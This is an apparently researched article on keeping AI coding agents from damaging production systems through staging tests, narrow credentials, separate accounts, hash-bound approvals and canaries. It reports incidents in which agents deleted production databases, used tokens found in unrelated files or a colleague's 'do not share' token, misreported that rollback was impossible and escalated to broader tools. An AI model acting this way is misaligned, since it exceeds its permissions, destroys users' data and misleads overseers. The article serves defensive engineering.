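Auge and colleagues tested Aether on eight invented scenarios, each with a correct and a faulty version of the change. Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes. Its precision, the share of blocked changes that were faulty, was 64%. Because there were equal numbers of correct and faulty changes, this means it also blocked about half of the correct ones. Such a system is useful for flagging risky changes, but engineers would often have to overrule it.

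They also tested two faulty changes that had caused real incidents at a large internet provider. Aether rejected both in every run, with a precision of 57% for one and 90% for the other, and took six to seven minutes per run. The tests ran on a laboratory copy with 25 routers, although the paper's conclusion describes the results as coming from "production environments". The copy preserved the real network's types of connection and configuration, but not its size. The tests show that Aether can recognise known faults in a copy, but not how well the copy predicts the live network, because nobody compared the two on new changes.

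In SENTINEL-RL, an agent recommends ways to contain an intruder, such as disconnecting a computer, and a "Response Sandbox" is supposed to try each one on a digital twin first. This could prevent the agent from disconnecting the only server that translates internet names into addresses, which would cut off everyone else too. However, Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no test of the sandbox. They measured only how fast the system loads data, how quickly it raises alerts, how accurately it identifies intrusions and how long a complete response takes. Their breakdown of the response time also omits the sandbox, and the other steps already add up to the full 6.33 seconds. The sandbox is a sensible proposal, but there is no evidence yet of whether it works or how much delay it adds.

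### What 30 clean trials establish

Suppose an agent's maintenance script runs 30 times in staging without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this limit, so the operator needs about 300 runs without a failure to bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

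The trials also have to be independent. Restoring the same snapshot 30 times and running the same command on it mostly repeats one trial, because a command that doesn't depend on chance or timing does the same thing each time. Thirty runs with different data, loads and times of day provide much more information.

Repeating a test works well for catching a failure that the copy reproduces only some of the time. In one incident that Aether replayed, a faulty change made the network lose half of the connections to certain addresses. A single test connection to one of those addresses would miss the fault half the time, but ten independent connections would all miss it only about once in 1,000 attempts.

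Repeated trials in staging can't reveal a failure that can't happen there. For example, `cd /srv/shop/old; rm -rf *` could pass 3,000 times in staging, where the account has permission to open the directory. If the account lacks that permission in production, `cd` fails and `rm` deletes files in the directory where the command started. The 3,000 passes would justify estimating a failure rate below 0.1% in staging, but they put no limit on the rate in production, where this command would fail every time.

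Williams and colleagues measured this kind of error by comparing their predictions with what happened after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Their worst prediction was for how often GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testing more conversations would have made the wrong prediction more precise but would not have corrected it.

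Simulations became more realistic when they drew on more of the real environment. The same researchers had a language model imitate the responses of a coding agent's tools, and another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator also had the project's files as they stood at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. An operator with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from an up-to-date copy of production than from another hundred runs on an old one.

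Even in a perfect copy of production, testing is unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million test runs. For such failures, backups and narrow permissions are more useful than further testing.

These calculations assume that each trial tests the same thing. If the operator gives an agent the same request 30 times, it may write 30 different scripts, then another in production. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this variation makes ordinary software tests unreliable and failures hard to trace. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that detects a test may also behave better than usual, or worse because simulated actions have no consequences. Both problems are reasons to test a fixed command.

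## How do separate accounts keep a command away from production?

Testing a command in staging is safe only if the account that runs it can't change production. Names such as `shop-staging` and `shop-prod` help people tell the two apart, but a server authorizes a command by checking the credential. If the same credential works in both environments, an agent that copies the wrong ID from a list has permission to damage production. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists such "collapsed environment boundaries" among six recurring faults in how companies set up coding agents.

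### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment on Railway. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage attached to a service, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

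The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent it to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company instructions, in a single request that contained this line:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The command contains neither "staging" nor "production". Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and deleting the volume also deleted the backups.

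When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though this one is consistent with the command. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requests them, and wrote that deleting a volume was far worse.

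PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### What the founder and Railway disagree about

Crane published the story more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway did recover it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reports the 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, PocketOS had waited 30 hours for an answer, and its customers were already working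 again with the old data.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's on the main events. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and the API deleted the volume immediately. The two accounts differ on the tokens and the backups.

Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", with no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens and that this one had account-wide scope, the broadest available. He conceded that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* describes three types of token. A project token works in only one environment of one project, which supports Railway's position on environments. Crane's claim about operations has some support, because none of the three types can be limited to,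 say, managing domains.

So a narrower token might not have saved the database. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, a staging token would not have worked, and a production token might still have let the agent delete the production volume. Keeping the file where the agent couldn't read it would have been more reliable.

Crane blames Railway for storing the backups in the same volume as the data. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure. He doesn't say which copy the company used for the recovery.

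Other customers can't count on the same recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, so Railway knew about this difference before the incident. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, extended the 48-hour soft delete to the API. It still doesn't cover a volume that the customer has wiped rather than deleted, according to a reply on Railway's support forum that month.

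### A separate identity that can mostly only read

The principle of least privilege is much older than coding agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 rule that in any system "the default situation is lack of access". It argues that coding agents reverse this default by inheriting their user's access.

An operator can give the agent its own operating-system user, database login and cloud identity. With the right file permissions, an agent running as a separate user can't open the developer's private files. The operator can also withdraw the agent's access without locking out the developer, and the logs show which of them ran a command. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) examines five security incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials and lists four types of failure, one of which is the inability to tell an agent's actions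 from its user's.

Separate accounts don't protect production if the agent signs in as the owner. On Railway, anything a person signs in to, including the command-line tool and MCP server, gets that person's project access, so an agent using the owner's login can see whatever the owner can. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proposal to add agent-specific credentials to OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another. With these credentials, a service could trace each request to the agent and to the person who authorised it.

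A new identity should start with no permissions, and in production it should usually get only permission to read. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can write:

```
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO shop_agent;
```

The agent can now read two tables, and PostgreSQL rejects a `DELETE` on either. This is safer than giving the agent an ordinary login and turning on `default_transaction_read_only`, because the agent can turn that setting off with one command. However, a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with its owner's permissions, so an account that can only read tables may still change them by calling the function.

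Here is a possible set of permissions for an agent that may read production but write only to staging:

| Resource | May the agent read it? | May the agent change it? | What the operator should test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging server and database | Yes | Yes | A deployment succeeds |
| Production orders and products | Yes | No | A query works and a write fails |
| Production customer details | No | No | A query fails |
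| Production web server | Logs only | No | Reading a log works and a restart fails |
| Production passwords and tokens | No | No | Opening the files fails |
| Backups | No | No | Listing and deleting both fail |
| The agent's own permissions | Yes | No | Granting itself a new role fails |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing both that such a boundary allows permitted actions and that it blocks forbidden ones, because a successful permitted action doesn't show what else the account can do. Testing a forbidden deletion on the real orders table could delete real data if the permissions are wrong. The administrator can instead query `has_table_privilege('shop_agent', 'orders', 'DELETE')` or attempt the deletion on an empty table with the same permissions.

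Read access raises the same privacy problem as a database clone. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% of software practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights. Limiting read access to particular tables addresses the concern about sensitive data. Only 23.4% ruled out permission to delete, which is worrying if it reflects what people allow in production.

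### One cloud account for each environment

In Amazon's cloud, an account is a container for servers, databases and the rules about who may use them. Google's projects and Microsoft's subscriptions serve a similar purpose. An identity in one Amazon account can't normally change anything in another unless somebody has allowed it.

If staging and production share an account, they stay separate only if every permission rule covers the right resources. An administrator who carelessly writes "allow everything" gives the staging agent control of production too. With separate accounts, the same rule exposes only staging. This protection fails if the agent's computer also holds a key to the production account.

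An incident led Replit, an online platform whose agent builds and runs software, to separate its databases. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to production. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

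Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. The instruction to freeze changes evidently hadn't removed the agent's ability to write to production, so it worked only if the agent obeyed. With separate databases and no production credential, an agent that ignores the same instruction can damage only the development data.

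The facts of a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are less clear. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. They said Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment.

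Amazon confirmed a "brief" disruption but blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. Amazon also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

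In its published reply, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The deletion could have resulted from both a bad choice by the agent and an overly broad role that permitted it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage, which is a good reason to fix the role even if the agent was also at fault. The company has since required peer review for production access.

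### Tokens that expire and cover one project

A separate account needs credentials, and many tools still use credentials that stay valid until someone revokes them. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid.

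Railway now advises developers to "choose the narrowest token that does the job". Its MCP server lets users choose which projects an agent can reach and avoids leaving tokens on disk. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after one hour. According to Railway, they also can't do more than the user's own role allows, though that may not restrict an owner's token much.

An agent can complete a nine-second deletion well before a one-hour token expires. Expiry mainly protects against the misuse of old tokens, such as one that a developer created for a domain change and then forgot. This protection can fail if the program also stores a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens after the first expires. An agent that finds the refresh token may be able to do the same.

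Official guidance specific to agents is still developing, but the general advice is well established. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a February 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that proposes a demonstration project on identity and authorisation for AI agents. It also cites a list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, that includes excessive permissions and long-lived secrets for "non-human identities".

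### Extra authority for a single task

Suppose the shop's agent, which can only read production, finds that customer searches are slow because the `orders` table lacks an index. Someone has to either let the agent create the index or create it themselves. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the task and having a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent never holds a permanent credential for production.

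The available permissions may be broader than the task requires, though. In PostgreSQL, creating an index requires the rights of the table's owner, who can also drop the table. An agent given those rights for ten minutes could delete every order in that time. It is safer to give the owner's credential to a small program that runs only the approved `CREATE INDEX` command. The agent can start that program but can't change the command or read the credential.

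*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) describes the same mismatch in banking. An ordinary OAuth grant might let an agent make transfers even though the user only wanted to send $100 to Bob. The paper's design instead derives the agent's authority from the user's request. This depends on interpreting the request correctly, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a task into permitted operations can be ambiguous.

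A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had several sufficient sets from which nothing could be removed, and these sets always authorised different operations. One set might let an agent read more data than the task needs, while another might let it change something. Somebody who knows the business has to choose between them, so the paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

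*Lingering Authority* (2026) tested temporary permissions with a system called PORTICO. Agents with only a narrow initial set of permissions completed 21% of the tasks in one test suite, because many tasks needed a resource just outside that set. With temporary grants for those resources, they completed 87%, with no recorded violations. In a smaller comparison, withdrawing the grants did not measurably reduce task performance. Results may be worse in real operations, because an operator has to judge which extra resources are legitimate, while the tests specify them in advance.

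Task-based permissions work only if the agent has no access to any other token. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential nobody has issued, however capable it becomes. That is true, but PocketOS's agent used a credential issued for another job.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

Backups need their own identity. A good arrangement is to run the backup program in a separate cloud account that the agent has no login for. The program can read the production database and add new copies to storage. It doesn't need permission to delete old copies, because the storage service can remove them automatically after a fixed period.

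It is easy to set up a separate backup store that an agent can still reach. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only offsite exports survive the deletion of a project or volume. It suggests keeping them in a separate Railway storage bucket or outside Railway, but its worked example creates the bucket inside the same project. An agent with an account-wide token, like the one at PocketOS, might be able to delete that bucket too. A store with another provider avoids this, as long as its password isn't in the project's settings, where the agent can read it.

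The guide also suggests adding a cleanup step to the backup script once old copies accumulate. The script then needs permission to delete backups, so an agent that can edit the script could delete them by mistake. Keeping the script and its credentials outside the agent's workspace is as important as keeping the storage in another account.

### Do agents choose narrow permissions themselves?

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can decide which permissions they need, which would leave operators with less work. For each of 120 terminal tasks, a model saw the instruction and the environment, then listed the files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Leading models often left out permissions the task needed while also granting access it didn't need, sometimes to sensitive files.

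More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, with some granting too many permissions and others too few. Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each permission on the list. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too restrictive, and made attacks less successful for every model tested. A model's list is therefore a reasonable draft, but a person or a separate check should approve it.

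*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when they already have more access than they need. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent could complete the task with any of six tools, three of which had higher privileges. The researchers then made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily because of problems unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors.

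Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, but the rate was below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Unnecessary use increased after narrower tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after one narrower tool failed, and in 35 after two failed. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, with 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

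The test is strict because it counts switching to a broader tool as an error if any narrower one remains untried. After two connection errors, some human administrators would probably switch too. The models tested are also several generations old. Still, the pattern resembles the PocketOS case, in which an agent met an obstacle and looked for a more powerful way around it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also describes an agent whose access token was refused and which then used a colleague's token from a file marked "do not share".

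### How much useful work does narrow access prevent?

The main objection to narrow permissions is that they stop agents from finishing their work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 terminal tasks. Each agent worked under three levels of restriction. At the first level, it had full administrator rights and open network access. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user. The third level, based on security controls published by NIST, also let it write to only a few directories and reach only approved websites.

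Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points at the strictest level. Part of the drop came from seven of the 89 tasks, which were impossible under the restrictions. On the other 82, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. The table shows the average results for those 82 tasks.

| Outcome (% of runs) | Administrator | Ordinary user | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
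| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Removing administrator rights alone accounted for about three-quarters of the average loss. The network and file restrictions took away fewer than two more points, although an agent already working around one limit may have been less affected by the next.

Narrow access also raised the average cost per task by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most, from about $46 to $123 for a full set of tasks. The researchers read 200 runs by one agent on two tasks and found that almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a program from source code because the agent couldn't install it normally.

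Agents rarely stopped when they met a restriction. They had no person to ask, and nobody had told them about the limits. An operator who tells agents about the limits and gives them someone to ask may lose less time and money. In a test container, an agent that tries to work around a restriction mostly wastes computing time, but on a real server it could search for another access token.

These results come from programming and system tasks in isolated containers, so they don't show how much a separate production account would hinder a company's work. They also measure only how much the restrictions lower the success rate, not how many accidents they prevent. But the objection is much weaker if the agent can still write freely in staging, where it does most of its work. A lower success rate in staging would be a nuisance, but in production a failed task usually does less harm than a deleted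 database.

Operators can also predict where the restrictions will cause trouble. Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest rules before looking at the agents' results. The agents' success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose solutions still worked, and from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a different solution. A company can similarly run its existing maintenance scripts in staging under the agent's account. If a script fails for lack of a permission, the operator can decide whether to grant it before an agent starts looking for another way.

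## How should a tested command be carried into production?

An agent that has tested a command in staging still has to run it in production. If the operator writes "that worked, now do the same in production", the model composes a new command from what remains of the conversation. Suppose it removed old log files in staging with this line:

`find /var/log/shop -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`

If production keeps its logs in `/srv/shop/log`, the agent has to change the path in the tested command, and it may mistype `+30` as `+3` while rewriting the line. Production may also have changed since the test. If an engineer has moved last year's logs into that directory for an investigation, even the correct command deletes files that somebody needs.

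### Freezing the command

An operator can prevent the first problem by having the agent write the command into a script once and a program run that same script in both test and production. Paths that differ between the two go into a settings file, which the reviewer reads along with the script. Thoughtworks' *Enabling evolutionary database development* describes this practice for databases, in teams where agents work alongside people. Each environment receives the same migration after the team has validated it in the previous one.

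Freezing the text doesn't freeze everything the command does. `find` selects the files when it runs, so the same line can delete different files on Tuesday than on Monday. The agent can freeze the selection as well:

```
find /srv/shop/log -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -print0 > /tmp/old-logs
xargs -0 rm -- < /tmp/old-logs
```

The first line deletes nothing, so the agent can run it in production and give the list to a reviewer. The second deletes only the files on the list, even if others have since passed the 30-day limit. It would still delete a new file saved under one of the old names, so for valuable files the list should also record each file's checksum.

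### Tying approval to one script and one target

A reviewer's approval can include a cryptographic hash of the script, because a "yes" in a chat window doesn't specify which version it covers. The command `sha256sum cleanup.sh` computes a 64-character hash of the file, and changing one letter of the script produces a different hash. The approval can also record the target, the expected starting state and an expiry time. Before running anything, a small program checks the script, target and starting state against the approval, and it stops if any of them differs or the approval has expired.

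Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend much the same for the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. They want each approval to cover a specific target and change, with conditions that the system checks again before execution. They also say that an agent's memory of an earlier approval must not authorise a later action, and that a second agent or script must not be able to reach the same resource by another route. The advice comes from people who run such systems, but the paper doesn't measure how many errors this advice prevents.

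The program that runs the script should first copy it to a place where the agent can't write, then hash and run the copy. Otherwise the agent could change the file between the check and the run, intending to improve it.

To check that it is connected to the production database, the program needs something a clone doesn't inherit, such as the server's address and certificate or the cloud provider's ID for the server. Looking for a stored row that reads "production" isn't enough, because a clone of the database contains the same row. If somebody made the clone by copying the disk, it also has the same PostgreSQL system identifier.

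### What a saved Terraform plan guarantees

In Terraform, `terraform plan -out=tfplan` saves the proposed actions to a file, and `terraform apply tfplan` carries out only those actions. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that users can't add planning options when applying a saved plan, because the file already contains the final decisions. Terraform treats passing the file as approval and doesn't ask for confirmation, even if the plan deletes resources, so the review has to happen before anyone runs the command.

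The saved plan file also records the state it started from. A HashiCorp forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, describes how Terraform checks this. Each version of Terraform's state file has a "lineage", which identifies the series it belongs to, and a "serial", a number that goes up with each new version. The plan contains both, and Terraform refuses to apply it if either differs from the latest state. In Grigorev's case, this check would have rejected a plan saved before the agent swapped in the older state file, provided the lineage or serial was different. It couldn't have helped with a plan made after the swap.

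Applying a plan also makes it stale. In another thread, *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user's apply failed partway, and Terraform then rejected the plan as stale. This is the right behaviour, since some of the changes may already have happened, but it means a half-finished run needs a new plan and a new approval.

The serial changes only when Terraform writes a new state. If an engineer changes a server through Amazon's website, the serial stays the same and the plan still looks current. *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) tested this by saving a plan to move a server from the type `t2.micro` to `t2.medium`, changing the server by hand to `t2.small`, and then applying the plan. Terraform made the server a `t2.medium` without reporting the manual change. This did no harm in the test, but a saved plan could undo an emergency change in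 the same way.

An operator can narrow this gap by making a fresh plan just before applying the saved one and comparing the two. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* gives commands that save both plans as text and run `diff` on them. If the plans match, the operator applies the saved one. However, the comparison covers only what Terraform tracks. If the saved plan deletes a server that was empty on Monday and a colleague has since stored customer files on it, the two plans still match.

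HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* also requires the apply step to use the same operating system, processor type and plugins as the plan step, and to apply the plan the reviewer read, not a later one. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one outstanding plan at a time and warns that Terraform can't detect whether the credentials for planning and applying belong to the same cloud account. An agent may well plan with a read-only credential while another program applies the plan, so the second program has to check the account number itself.

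### What Prisma 8 checks before a migration

Prisma, whose older command emptied several production databases, has built similar checks into version 8. The following description is the company's own and includes no measurement of how many accidents the checks prevent. *We closed 330 of your most-requested issues with Prisma ORM 8* (Datta, 2026) described the version in October as a release candidate that Prisma expected to finish later that year.

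Prisma 8 hashes a description of the schema and stores the hash in the database as a marker. Each migration records its starting and ending hashes. Prisma's *Applying a migration* explains that the command `db migrate` reads the marker and runs only migrations that lead from there to the chosen version. If the marker records a version that isn't in the migration history, the command stops before changing anything.

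The developer or agent edits a TypeScript file, which Prisma compiles into a list of operations called `ops.json`. According to Prisma's *How migrations work*, production runs only the compiled list. Each operation has a label such as "additive" or "destructive", and Madden describes the queries that check the database before and after it. To add a column called `phone`, Prisma checks that the column is missing, adds it, then checks that it exists. On PostgreSQL, the whole run is one transaction, so a failed check undoes all its changes. On MongoDB, changes from steps that finished before the failure remain.

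These checks have gaps that matter for an agent. `db migrate` applies destructive operations without asking for confirmation, so a reviewer has to find them beforehand with `migration show`. Prisma's *The migration graph* says that the check before the run reads only the marker, not the tables, so it misses a column that somebody changed by hand. Madden writes that a wrong connection string also leads to a refusal, which holds if the two databases are at different versions. But the marker identifies a schema version, not a particular database, so if staging and production are both at version `4437973`, a migration meant for staging passes the check in production.

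Prisma also won't run an `ops.json` that somebody has edited by hand, because the file no longer matches its recorded hash. But an agent that edits the TypeScript file and compiles it again gets a new, valid hash. A valid hash shows that the files belong together but not that anyone approved them, so the approval has to include the hash and be stored somewhere the agent can't write to. The reviewer should also read the compiled operations, since Prisma doesn't yet check at run time that they match the TypeScript.

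In July, Madden announced a service that would run migrations remotely, so neither the developer nor the agent would need the database password. It would first try the migrations on a copy of production and make a backup. This would close several of these gaps, but Prisma's current documentation still lists the trial on a copy as "not built yet".

### Removing a column, from the first test to the last backup

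Suppose the shop's `customers` table has a `fax` column, and 31,400 of the 200,000 customers have a number in it. The owner believes nobody uses the column and asks an agent to remove it.

The agent starts in a sandbox, with an empty PostgreSQL database and some invented customers. It removes the `fax` column and runs the shop's automated tests. The order form fails because it still reads that column, so the agent corrects the form. The owner then releases the new version before anyone changes the live table.

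For the dry run, the agent uses a transaction that it rolls back:

`BEGIN; ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN fax; ROLLBACK;`

The agent uses a clone to test the `ALTER TABLE` command that drops the fax number column. In production, even an `ALTER TABLE` that is later rolled back blocks every other query on the table while its transaction is open. PostgreSQL returns an error because a view (a stored query) called `mailing_list` depends on the column. The error message includes a hint to add `CASCADE`, which would delete the view as well. If the agent followed the hint, the command would succeed but break the mailing list. The agent instead asks the owner, who tells it to rewrite the view without the fax numbers.

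The full rehearsal also takes place on a clone. *Database branching with Lakebase*, a Thoughtworks text about one vendor's product, reports that cloning a terabyte-scale database takes about a second. The clone shows, as far as any copy can, how the script behaves on the shop's real data, but it won't reveal that the accountant has a spreadsheet that reads `fax` directly from production once a quarter.

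So the first change in production is only a new name:

`ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN fax TO fax_unused;`

If the spreadsheet asks for `fax`, it now gets an error, and the owner can undo the change in seconds by renaming the column back. After 100 days, long enough to include a quarterly report, the agent prepares the real removal:

```
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';
LOCK TABLE customers IN ACCESS EXCLUSIVE MODE;
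CREATE TABLE archive.customer_fax AS
  SELECT id, fax_unused FROM customers;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN fax_unused;
COMMIT;
```

The script stops if it waits more than two seconds to lock the table, so a long-running report can't hold up the script and all the customer requests queued behind it. The lock prevents anyone from changing a number between the copy and the removal. Both steps run in one transaction, so an error in either cancels both.

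Before asking for approval, the agent runs this script on a fresh clone and then tests whether the change can be undone. It adds back an empty `fax` column, fills it from the archive table and compares all 31,400 numbers with those in an untouched clone. A reverse migration that only adds the column again would restore the schema but leave every field empty. A guide to Prisma hosted by Mintlify warns that such reverse migrations give "a false sense of security", partly because they can't restore dropped data.

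The owner then reads the script and the test results and approves this:

```
script   remove-fax.sql, SHA-256 4be1...
target   database "shop" on db-prod-1, account 7731
start    view and column as tested; at most 31,400 fax numbers
expires  today, 18:00
```

The count may have fallen because some customers have closed their accounts. If it has risen, some program is still writing to the column under its new name, and the run has to stop.

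A separate program checks these conditions and runs the script with the table owner's credential, which the agent never receives. Dropping a column can't be restricted to 5% of the customers, so the short lock, the fixed script and the single database limit this step instead. A company with one database per country could start with the smallest one.

Afterwards, the program checks that the number of customers is unchanged, that the archive holds the expected numbers and that a test order goes through. Du and colleagues make the general point that a completed command doesn't prove that the service works. If the connection breaks during the `COMMIT`, it may be unclear whether the column was removed, so the program has to check for the column before it tries again.

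The owner sets the stop rule in advance. If a check fails, or more than 1% of orders fail in the next 15 minutes, the program starts nothing else and calls the owner. The agent may investigate with its read-only account, but it must not try to fix the problem.

The table shows when the fax numbers actually become unrecoverable, assuming that the shop keeps its backups for 30 days.

| Day | Step | How the owner can get the numbers back |
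|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rename the column | Rename it back |
| 100 | Copy the column to the archive and drop it | Add the column and fill it from the archive |
| 190 | Delete the archive table | Restore an older backup on a separate server and copy the archive from it |
| 220 | The last backup that contains the archive expires | Not possible |

The loss becomes final on day 220, when the storage service automatically deletes an old backup. If the agent had dropped the column on day 0 without an archive, the loss would have become final on day 30. Each delay gives people more time to notice a mistake, but the shop also keeps personal data for longer. If the shop is removing the column because it is legally required to delete the numbers, it needs a much shorter schedule.

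### Trying a change on a few servers first

When a change affects many servers, operators can first apply it to a few, called a canary, and watch them for a limited time before changing the rest. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it only 5% of the traffic keeps the overall error rate to 1%, compared with 20% if every server ran it.

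An error rate of 1% is easy to miss among ordinary failures, so Google advises measuring the canary and the other servers separately. It also advises against comparing the whole system before and after a change, because traffic differs between a Sunday and a Monday even when nothing has been changed.

The number of servers a canary needs depends on what share of the fleet the fault affects. Suppose a script fails on the 5% of servers that have an older disk driver. In a large fleet, the chance that 20 randomly chosen servers are all unaffected is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a canary of that size has about a 64% chance of including at least one affected server. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 servers. Following the 20-server canary with a second stage of 60 more servers raises it to 98%.

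These figures assume that the canaries are chosen at random. Operators often use their newest or least busy servers instead, and none of those may have the old driver. If operators know which kinds of server they have, picking a few of each is better than picking at random. They can still miss the fault when an affected server is included. A cleanup script that deletes the wrong files may not cause an error until somebody looks for those files, so the check has to compare the files themselves.

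A canary protects least when it shares resources with the other servers. Google warns that a canary may use the same data store as the other servers, so a bad canary can harm them too. If an agent installs a new version of the shop's software on one of 20 web servers and that version writes wrong prices to the shared database, customers see the wrong prices on every server.

Some evidence from companies suggests that canaries are useful for software releases. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, but the article promotes a tool Google helped build. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (Dauginis and Chen) reports that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. Dauginis and Chen expect such checks to become more important as AI writes more code.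 Neither source covers administrative commands, which are often harder to reverse than a release.

### Why three safeguards may protect no better than one

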